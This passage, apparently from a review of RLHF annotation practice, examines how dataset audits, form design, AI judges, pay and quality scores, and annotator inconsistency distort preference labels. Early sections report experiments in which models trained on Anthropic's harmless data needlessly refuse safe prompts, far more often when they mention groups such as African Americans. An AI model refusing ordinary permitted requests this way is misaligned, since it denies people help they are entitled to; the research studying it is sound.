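The auditors coded each conversation once, then coded 400 of them a second time. The two codings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the sizes of the three categories, a kappa of 0.50 means that the two codings matched in about 70 percent of cases. The totals for each category hardly changed, so the overall split is more reliable than the category assigned to any one conversation. This check would not detect a bias that all the auditors shared.

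They then took three older models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained each on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many worded in ways that might trigger a needless refusal, and 200 unsafe ones. The table gives the percentages of safe and unsafe prompts refused, in that order.

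| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

The models learned from the harmless part to refuse unsafe requests, but they also learned to refuse safe ones, and did so much more often when the requests mentioned certain groups. In a further test that put different identity terms into the same prompts, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 percent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 percent that mentioned Hispanic people. For "young" and "older", the rates were 30 and 20 percent.

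Filtering out the identity terms removed only about 4 percent of the training examples but cut GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by almost a third. This suggests GPT-2 had learned to associate group names with danger. The effect was smaller for OPT and absent for Pythia. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts after filtering, and the auditors did not present the filtered dataset as an improvement.

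These refusal rates come from a program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it may have counted some expressions of confusion as refusals. The auditors had coded that kind of confusion separately by hand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2's replies after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the helpful part, and some of these replies were apologies for not understanding the question.

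The experiments also can't show how much a definition of "harmful" would have helped, since nobody collected a second dataset with one.

### Were the labels ever meant to mark good answers?

A defender of the dataset could object that the workers only said which of two replies was worse, as Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge. On this view, finding that a preferred reply is harmful doesn't show that the label is wrong, because the other reply may have been worse.

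The objection is largely right when the data is used to fit a reward model. The model can correctly learn that a harmful reply is better than a worse one, and what it learns can apply to other replies. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on both parts of the dataset were much less harmful than models trained on the helpfulness data alone.

Developers also use the preferred replies as examples to copy. Chehbouni and colleagues followed a published recipe in which the model first learns to imitate the preferred replies and then learns from comparisons. Imitation treats each preferred reply as a good answer, but by the auditors' count, about 88 percent of those in the harmless part were not good answers. Because every model went through both steps, the experiments do not show how many of the needless refusals came from imitation.

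Comparisons alone would not have fully solved the problem. If few pairs contain a thoughtful refusal, a reward model has little chance to learn that such a refusal is better than a confused reply. Bai and colleagues warned in a footnote that conversations in the harmless part of the dataset became less desirable as they went on, because the workers kept choosing the worse reply. They called this "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

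A form can ask whether each answer is safe as well as which answer is better. For BeaverTails, another public dataset, annotators first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45 percent of the preferred answers were still harmful, almost the same share as in Anthropic's dataset. Unlike in Anthropic's dataset, a developer can identify these answers from their labels and avoid copying them.

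### Counting the values in a dataset

Auditors need categories too, and these limit what they can find. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which human values feedback datasets contain. They drew up seven groups of values from the philosophical literature and assigned one to each of 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset. Information seeking accounted for 37 percent of the items, wisdom and knowledge for 31 percent, and the smallest group, justice and human and animal rights, for 3 percent. The coders agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items after discussing the categories extensively.

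Obi and colleagues included both preferred and rejected replies, so these figures describe what the conversations were about better than what annotators preferred. If a value is equally common in both kinds of reply, it doesn't help a reward model distinguish between them. Allowing only one value per item also loses information, since a question about the history of civil rights could be about both knowledge and justice.

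### The same tweets on five forms

The audits examined existing labels, but isolating the effect of a form requires varying the form while keeping the material the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) did this with 3,000 tweets and 917 annotators in the United States. The study gave all the annotators the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the form. Three annotators judged each tweet in each version.

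| Version of the form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators using the fourth version applied a quarter more hate-speech labels than those using the first, though the tweets and definitions were the same. Those using the single screen applied the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect that this version is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators also labelled fewer tweets as offensive when they judged offensiveness in a second pass through the tweets rather than the first.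 Tiredness might explain this, but the experiment did not test it.

A standard correction for such effects seems unlikely to work. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, summarised by Kern and colleagues, the single screen produced the most offensive-language labels, at 40.0 percent, compared with 35.4 and 33.8 percent for the two-screen versions. Question order also mattered in that experiment, as annotators labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second.

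These experiments show that layout can change labels even when the instructions stay the same. They do not show how large the effect would be for pairs of chatbot replies. Asking about harmlessness before helpfulness might change labels as much as reordering questions about a tweet does, or much less if one reply is plainly better.

### What annotators are supposed to contribute

Not every influence on a label is a distortion. A developer writes a guideline in order to influence annotators, so calling its effect a distortion requires some idea of what the labels should have recorded. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

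- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves.
- **Evidence:** annotators help the designers find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the model should behave, even if the designers disagree.

Suppose a guideline tells annotators to prefer short replies, and annotators who like long ones obey. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement, the guideline has worked. If they are supposed to provide evidence of what users like, the guideline has distorted that evidence. If they were given the authority to decide which replies are better, the designers have taken some of it back.

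Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers makes sense for that purpose, but not for finding out what the public thinks.

The work of Bai and colleagues fits the evidence role better. They did not filter workers by agreement and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". It was therefore reasonable to leave "harmful" undefined, since a definition would have replaced the opinions they wanted to collect. However, they chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, so the labels are poor evidence of what people in general consider harmful. They also discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks made the workers less independent, though perhaps unavoidably.

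Many guidelines leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might apply what they take to be company policy, another might use a personal standard, and a third might guess what most people would say. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why annotators often disagree, which is plausible but untested. Outsiders usually can't find out what the developer intended either. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert notes that OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but that outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI applies it when collecting data.

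Coyne's distinction justifies some effects of instructions, but not the differences that Kern and colleagues found. Whichever role a developer has in mind, the number of screens shouldn't affect whether a tweet is labelled hateful.

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities and giving annotators a role suited to each. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone, ask people with relevant knowledge whether the dose of a medicine is right, and let a representative group decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. This would remove the need for one overall verdict, but somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and Coyne leaves open who that should be.

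### AI judges that follow a written rule

A developer who replaces annotators with an AI judge must write the standard down. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but switched to AI feedback for harmlessness. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints the full instructions for one such judge, which must answer yes or no to whether a reply is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care".

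Using an AI judge removes some of the problems with human labels. Fatigue and concerns about pay don't affect its judgments, and it receives the same instructions with every case. If the developer changes the rule, it can have the old cases relabelled instead of combining labels made under two different standards.

Other problems remain. The rule's author now decides that careless advice counts as harm, which Anthropic had left its workers to decide. The judge still gives one answer to several questions, and the rule does not define "modesty" or "care". Coyne argues that the model fills such gaps with meanings learned from its training text, which may reflect community standards, independent moral reasoning or a mixture of the two.

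The form also affects how AI judges label. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment to seven models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 but including no Claude or Gemini models. They kept the definitions fixed and varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language separately or together (and in which order), whether it was given one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

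When a model repeated the task under the same design, the median kappa between its labels was 0.91. Between designs, the median fell to 0.76, and agreement with the human majority was 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and design. A developer who checked a judge only by rerunning the same design would find it very consistent and miss most of this variation.

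Reiter and colleagues also compared the models with the human annotators, using only the designs that did not ask for confidence. The models' share of positive labels varied 1.4 times as much across designs as the annotators' share for offensive language, and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are approximate because the human and AI forms were not identical. Asking both questions together lowered the annotators' share of offensive-language labels by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Testing a form on people is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect an AI judge's labels.

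Asking a model judge for a confidence score does not solve the problem. The request itself raised the share of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points, and the scores tracked how well the models agreed with their own labels more closely than how well they agreed with people.

Earlier work found that AI judges tend to favour longer replies, replies from models similar to themselves, and whichever reply comes first when they label preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects for bias by having the judge label a small set of pairs that people have already labelled. The difference between the judge's labels and the human labels gives an estimate of the judge's bias, which the method subtracts during training on a much larger set of pairs with only AI labels. The method also adjusts for differences in how the replies in the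 two sets of pairs were generated.

A simplified example shows why this works better than adding a few human labels to the AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer reply in 70 percent of 9,000 pairs. On another 1,000 similar pairs, the judge again prefers the longer reply in 70 percent, but people prefer it in only 60 percent. Mixing the 9,000 AI labels with the 1,000 human ones gives 69 percent, so almost all the bias remains. Subtracting the measured 10-point difference from the judge's 70 percent gives 60 percent.

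In tests on sentiment, summarisation and short dialogues, the corrected method performed nearly as well as training entirely on human labels. But it treats those labels as correct. If people chose the longer reply partly because of how the form was laid out, the correction would teach the model to favour longer replies too.

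## Pay, quotas and quality scores

Human labels come from paid workers, who often have a quota to meet and a quality score to maintain. The quota or the score can change which answer a worker gives, even when the form and the guideline stay the same.

This is the same reactivity that Seidman and Couzens suspected when police undervalued stolen goods. The best-known statement of the problem is Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s: the more an organisation relies on a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor.

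A patrol officer whose superiors count traffic stops can make more stops or write up stops that never happened. Annotators can also change the work or the record. Those paid a fixed amount per task may read faster, and those paid a bonus for agreeing with a reviewer may enter whatever answer they expect the reviewer to want.

### What two annotation centres counted

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studied these pressures through 160 hours of observation at two annotation centres in India between June and August 2022. The annotators matched products for price comparisons, checked road signs for a mapping system and corrected bills for shops without cashiers. The study did not cover preference labels, and its fieldwork ended before ChatGPT came out.

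Clients paid either for a fixed volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day, or for a fixed number of full-time annotators. Before starting a new kind of task, the centre ran a trial to see how many an annotator could finish in an hour, and the client had to approve the result. In one mapping project the trial gave 50 tasks an hour, but the client expected 60 to 70, which would cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. A senior manager objected that nobody can keep up the pace of a single trial hour when repeating the same task all day, but the client had the final say.

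The centres' managers were in a weak position to resist because they wanted bigger contracts from the same clients. One centre checked every task at its own expense, although the client had not asked it to. It rated its own quality at 99.5 percent and used the figure in a proposal asking the client to fund dedicated checkers.

Annotators logged their finished tasks in a shared spreadsheet every hour. One team lead told them they could leave for lunch only if they had finished 25 tasks in the hour. On the shopping project, where tasks arrived unevenly, a daily report compared each person's average time with a baseline and marked it green or red. Managers then combined productivity, accuracy and "goodwill" into a performance score from 1 to 4. Goodwill included compliance, flexibility and how often someone asked for time off.

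Whenever a checker changed an annotator's answer, the centre recorded the original answer as the annotator's error, even if it was correct. An accuracy rate calculated this way measures how often checkers left the annotator's answers unchanged. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe no procedure for contesting an error; the disputes they report were about targets.

The error count also discouraged annotators from using their judgement on difficult cases, even though the client had hired them because its software could not resolve such cases. An annotator called Teju could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could her colleagues. One of them advised her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!"

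Skipping ambiguous cases raises annotators' accuracy scores without making them any better at the job. Suppose they get 98 percent of 900 clear cases right and 60 percent of 100 ambiguous ones. Their accuracy is 94.2 percent if they answer everything and 98 percent if they skip the ambiguous cases.

Annotators also helped one another, but the centre's records assigned each answer to one person. Three or four of them once worked out a single shopping bill together, each following a different child through the shop on video. If annotators discussed preference labels in the same way, two matching labels might look like independent judgements when they came from the same conversation.

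### What annotators can lose

Some projects require annotators to have a minimum score before they can work. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on labelling personal data, describes a project that admitted only candidates with a quality score of at least 85 percent. Annotators' scores then came from reviewers' checks. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which collected sentiment labels for comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, required a kappa of at least 0.65. Test items made up 2 percent of the work, and the project paused and retrained annotators whose agreement fell too low. It also kept both annotators' original labels alongside the final decision, so later researchers can see what the validators changed.

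Excluding annotators can have little direct effect on the results. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), contractors graded documents for $35 an hour, and a separate team could exclude them for low agreement with other annotators. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4 to 72.3 percent. But this check can't show whether the possibility of exclusion influenced the 46 annotators who stayed.

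The threat presumably matters more to people with few alternatives. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a doctoral student who had read that some contractors elsewhere earned $1 to $2 an hour, and who then earned $100 an hour writing difficult questions for OpenAI. The student's group learned from Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation, that some annotators depend on this work for their main income and often don't feel free to choose another project.

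Anecdotes about pay disputes at the large vendors are hard to interpret. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, an annotation platform. The user complained about people who cheated, lost their access and then protested that they had not been paid. Those people might deny cheating, and a platform that removed honest annotators for disagreeing with reviewers would attract much the same protests as one that removed cheats. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would need the disputed labels and the reviewers' reasons.

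### Paid to agree with the reviewer

HeyGen Research's *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report on a model that generates videos of talking people, describes paying freelancers base pay plus bonuses tied to how often they agreed with reviewers' audits. More than 100 freelancers rated and compared videos, for instance on whether the lips matched the speech and the face still looked like the same person. Some of their comparisons became preference labels for training. A leaderboard tracked their accuracy and consistency, and the top performers got first access to better-paid tasks. Those who fell below a threshold had to do recalibration exercises.

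Suppose a scheme pays annotators 50 cents when their choice matches the reviewer's. An annotator thinks reply A is better but expects the reviewer to choose B with probability 0.7. Recording B would earn the annotator an expected 35 cents, and recording A would earn 15. An annotator who cares only about the money would therefore record B instead of the honest answer.

Suppose that 70 percent of annotators prefer B to A. If they answer honestly, two of them chosen at random will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they all record B because they expect the reviewer to choose it and want the bonus for matching, agreement rises to 100 percent. The labels would look much more reliable, but they would no longer show that 30 percent of annotators preferred A.

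HeyGen credits its system with keeping agreement between annotators above 85 percent on every type of task. That figure alone doesn't measure how much of the agreement came from careful viewing and how much from annotators learning what reviewers like. The difference may not matter much for lip movements, where there is something definite to see and a good reviewer will usually notice it. It may matter more when annotators judge which of two faces has the more natural expression, which is closer to a matter of taste.

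The effect of a bonus for agreeing with the reviewer also depends on the annotator's role. If annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgement, in Coyne's terms, and the reviewer applies the guideline well, then predicting the reviewer's label is close to doing the job. But if the labels are supposed to be evidence of what the annotators themselves think, the bonus gives them a financial reason to withhold their own opinions when they expect the reviewer to disagree.

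### Catching careless work

The case for quality scores is that, without any check, an annotator who clicks at random earns as much as one who reads both replies, and probably earns it faster. But bad labels also have causes other than carelessness. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue that researchers tend to blame annotators for problems that begin with vague instructions, poor task design or low pay. Stricter scoring does little to fix an unclear guideline, and may just teach annotators to guess what the guideline means.

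Test items with known answers can catch random clicking without rewarding agreement on every pair. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds in a preference-labelling experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Some were ordinary-looking pairs for which a reward model predicted the answer with high confidence, and others gave an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking pairs better separated annotators who did well on the rest of the task from those who did badly, probably because they were harder to spot. All the annotators were eligible for a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether offering one made people more careful.

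Test items work best when the answer is clear, so passing them shows that an annotator was paying attention but reveals little about how they handle pairs on which thoughtful people disagree. If a reward model selects the items, an annotator may also fail by noticing something the model did not detect. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the selection.

Adding more test items helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If an annotator's effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether they would pass would shrink exponentially as the number of items, n, grew. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can take a little less care, which brings them back towards the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract that still secures the desired effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). At that rate,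 going from 25 items to 100 would reduce the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

A developer can also monitor agreement without tying pay to it. *ReportLogic* (2026), which assessed the logic of AI-written research reports, set its annotators' pay in advance, regardless of their answers, but still tracked agreement and used an expert adjudicator. Fixed pay removes the bonus for guessing the majority view, although annotators who hope for more work may still want to please the adjudicator. It also provides no financial reward for extra care, so it suits small groups of selected annotators (*ReportLogic* had 25) better than a large anonymous crowd.

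### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, for questions that nobody can mark as right or wrong. The rules score each person's answers against other people's. As *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) explains, many such schemes had long allowed stable patterns of behaviour that paid better than honesty and revealed nothing. If people were paid simply for agreeing, for example, everyone could choose the first reply every time. Another concern was that paying people this way might turn honest workers into strategic ones.

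*Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes a rule for scoring comparisons that uses three annotators and three replies, A, B and C. The first annotator compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. If the first prefers A to B, they gain a point if the second prefers C to B and lose a point if the third prefers C to A. If A really is better than B, C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. If everyone picks the reply listed first, the gain and the loss cancel out.

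Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that paying annotators simply for agreeing with each other can also reward honesty when they rank replies. Their rule compares two annotators' rankings, adding a point for each pair of replies they put in the same order and subtracting one for each pair they put in the opposite order. If one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

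Under this rule, annotators earn more by answering honestly if they expect others to be more likely to share each of their comparisons than to reverse it. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone reads them, and each annotator identifies the better one 80 percent of the time. Someone who finds A better should then expect another annotator to choose A 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so recording A gives the higher expected pay. Honest answers to a yes-or-no question may earn less. If nearly everyone marks nearly every reply "acceptable", an annotator who spots a bad one earns more by marking it acceptable too.

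The annotator who expected the reviewer to choose B was relying on something besides the quality of the two replies, perhaps a belief that the reviewer usually favours long ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule works less well when people can coordinate on a cue like this. They suggest shuffling and rephrasing the replies separately for each annotator, which would prevent everyone from agreeing to pick the first one but would not necessarily hide that one reply is three times as long as the other.

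Where the assumptions hold, the rule gives an unusually strong guarantee that an annotator is at least as likely to reach any given score by answering honestly as by lying, if the other annotators are honest. This is useful when people need a minimum score to keep their work, because they may care more about staying above it than about their average pay. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated rankings and on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Average pay fell as they scrambled a person's sushi ranking, but honest answers had no advantage at some payment levels. Nobody in these tests was choosing answers to earn money under the rule, so the tests can't show how paid annotators would behave.

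### When annotators consult the same chatbot

AI-written answers are now a familiar problem in paid online research. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 reported seeing some written by a language model. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

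These figures can't be turned into a rate for preference labels, because a choice between A and B has no writing style that could reveal the use of AI. Using AI is also not always against the rules. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a preference data project, included sentences about using language models. The developers deleted those sentences when they gave the guideline to AI judges. Zhu and Rzeszotarski point out that someone asked, without further explanation, to identify "a good output from a chatbot" might consult ChatGPT in good faith.

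Copying from a chatbot defeats agreement-based pay, because two annotators who copy the same model will agree almost all the time and may well earn more than two who judge the replies themselves. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score only the agreement that an AI label can't explain. The developer first has a model label the same pairs of replies. Then, among pairs with the same AI label, the developer compares how often two annotators agree on the same pair with how often their answers match on different pairs.

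For example, among the pairs for which the AI chose A, people might choose A 90 percent of the time on half and 30 percent of the time on the other half. Two honest annotators would then agree on the same pair 70 percent of the time on average, but their answers to different pairs would match only 52 percent of the time. The 18-point difference reflects what they noticed beyond the AI's label. Two annotators who copied the AI would match 100 percent of the time in both cases, so their score would be zero.

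Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of subjective labels, using answers from five language models and simulated cheaters, and found it more robust than the alternatives they tried. It works best if the developer's AI labels come from the same model the annotators are using. It is designed to detect people who copy or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly. An annotator who forms an opinion on every pair and then replaces some of those opinions with the chatbot's answers is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues think catching this may require checking many labels against known answers, which questions of taste do not have.

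## How annotators and reviewers use their discretion

Annotators, reviewers and developers can all change the dataset through choices that guidelines and pay schemes leave open. An annotator who finds two replies equally good usually has to pick one. A reviewer then decides whether to accept that choice, and the developer decides whether to train on it.

### From no opinion to a real one

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts annotators' answers by how much they reveal about what the person values. Non-attitudes reveal the least, since the annotator has no preference and answers only because the form requires an answer. Constructed preferences reveal a little more. The annotator forms them on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording might have produced a different answer. Genuine preferences reveal the most and tend to stay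 stable over time. The paper adds a fourth type, measurement artefacts, for answers that reflect a problem with the task, such as an annotator misunderstanding the scale.

A single label looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes at least one more answer from the same person. The paper proposes four consistency checks:

- Show the same item again later.
- Ask the same thing in different words.
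- Show the same two replies in the opposite order.
- Compare answers to different items that involve the same value.

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee a useful label. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be very consistent, even if the developer meant something else.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In the first, PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and some rated the same reply more than once. One annotator three times saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Out of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. The two replies were identical in only 65 of those 136, so in the others the annotator may have had a good reason to give different scores.

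The researchers then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. They counted 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The classification partly depended on whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they counted all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Some of these annotators may have been careless, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness is at most part of the explanation.

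The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores on prompts with similar meanings. Across three pairs that they considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 percent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

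The two reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. Annotators rated the first one 15 points higher on average, while the prompts within each of the other two pairs received almost identical average ratings. The first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, which many annotators may have thought made it worse. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

### What happens when the inconsistent annotators are removed

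The paper's best-known result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency:

1. Three language models assigned the prompts to themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three models agreed.
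2. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, the researchers calculated the variance of the ratings, which is larger when the ratings are more spread out.
3. They compared this variance with a random baseline for the same annotator, to allow for the fact that some people use more of the scale than others.

Both headline numbers overstate the effect of filtering out the less consistent half of the annotators. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. According to the paper's appendix, removing that half changes 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3 percent, and removing the more consistent half instead changes 11. The 18.6 percent probably comes from adding these together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent.

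A more serious problem is that variance within a theme may not measure inconsistency. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Suppose one annotator rates five increasingly dangerous prompts about self-harm at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while another rates them all at 90. The second has zero variance and looks perfectly consistent, but the first may have read the prompts more carefully. The baseline adjusts for how each person uses the scale, but not for real differences between the prompts.

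Reacting mainly to the topic could also explain why annotators who scored as more consistent gave higher harm ratings, since people who do this may rate even a mild question about self-harm as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the same pattern as evidence that unstable judgements tend to be too permissive. Deciding between these explanations would require showing annotators identical prompts more than once.

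Filtering gives more weight to people who rate prompts as harmful, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the ratings more accurate. That evidence would have to come from outside the ratings, for example from expert assessments of whether answering a prompt could get someone hurt. For prompts where the disagreement is about values, there may be no correct rating. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

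Repeating a few items would be a more direct test, and it is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 percent of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeated items would identify people whose answers are close to random, but they wouldn't show whether those people lacked an opinion or changed their minds for a good reason.

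### Could strain change what annotators prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions can push many annotators' judgements in the same direction. They are particularly concerned about people who read distressing material for long periods. In their model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B depends on the annotator's state, s, which includes mood and attention. The dataset reflects the average over all the states in which people worked:

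p̄ = E[pₛ]

Here pₛ is the probability of choosing A in state s, E means the average over states, and p̄ is the resulting probability in the dataset. If there are only two states, normal and strained, this becomes:

p̄ = p₀ + f × δ

In this version, p₀ is the probability that an unstrained annotator chooses A, f is the share of labels from strained annotators, and δ is how much strain changes that probability. Suppose unstrained annotators choose A half the time, a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. A is then chosen in 53 percent of the labels (0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15).

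Collecting more labels would not average out this 3-point shift, because many annotators share the bias. The shift would cancel out only if strain pushed some annotators towards A and others equally towards B.

Shared working conditions could also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and provide one label each, and labels from the same group have a correlation of 0.1. These labels would contain about as much information as 48 independent labels (1,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.1)). The figure of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels.

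Their specific hypothesis is that strained annotators prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that take longer to get to practical advice. They make five predictions:

1. Annotators' preference for such replies increases with their total exposure to distressing content.
2. Models trained on their labels show this style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
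3. Models trained with different workforces under different conditions differ most on emotionally charged prompts.
4. When users are distressed, the affected models offer a lot of validation compared with coping strategies or referrals.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a user mentioning suicidal thoughts, the affected models are more likely to engage supportively than to give a standard refusal.

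Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have published a plan for testing these ideas, but no results. Their proposed pilot would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of emotional style work, but it couldn't show whether strain caused that style.

Only the first prediction is about the annotators themselves, and testing it requires records that outsiders can't get. The other four could come true for other reasons, such as a company wanting its chatbot to sound warm. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who compare replies. The hypothesis is plausible, but it should not yet count as a known distortion in preference data.

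A vendor could test the first prediction by randomly giving some annotators distressing prompts and others ordinary ones, then asking both groups to compare the same replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such experiments would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

### When disagreement becomes an error

Review concentrates discretion in fewer people. Suppose one reviewer checks the work of ten annotators who each produce 1,000 labels, and a fifth of the pairs are close calls. If the reviewer tends to prefer the longer reply, one person's taste could determine 2,000 labels.

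Some corrections fix mistakes, such as an annotator missing the word "not" in a question, while others replace one reasonable opinion with another. If the file keeps only the final label, the two look the same. The Indian annotation centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied also treated them the same, counting any change by a checker as the annotator's error.

Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, found similar habits among 52 people in the United States who had commissioned data work, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some of these requesters treated the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it. Others compared submissions with their own answers. One described part of the process as subjective and "more or less ad hoc". Requesters rarely wondered who had produced data that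 looked good, but tended to blame "bad actors" for data that looked bad.

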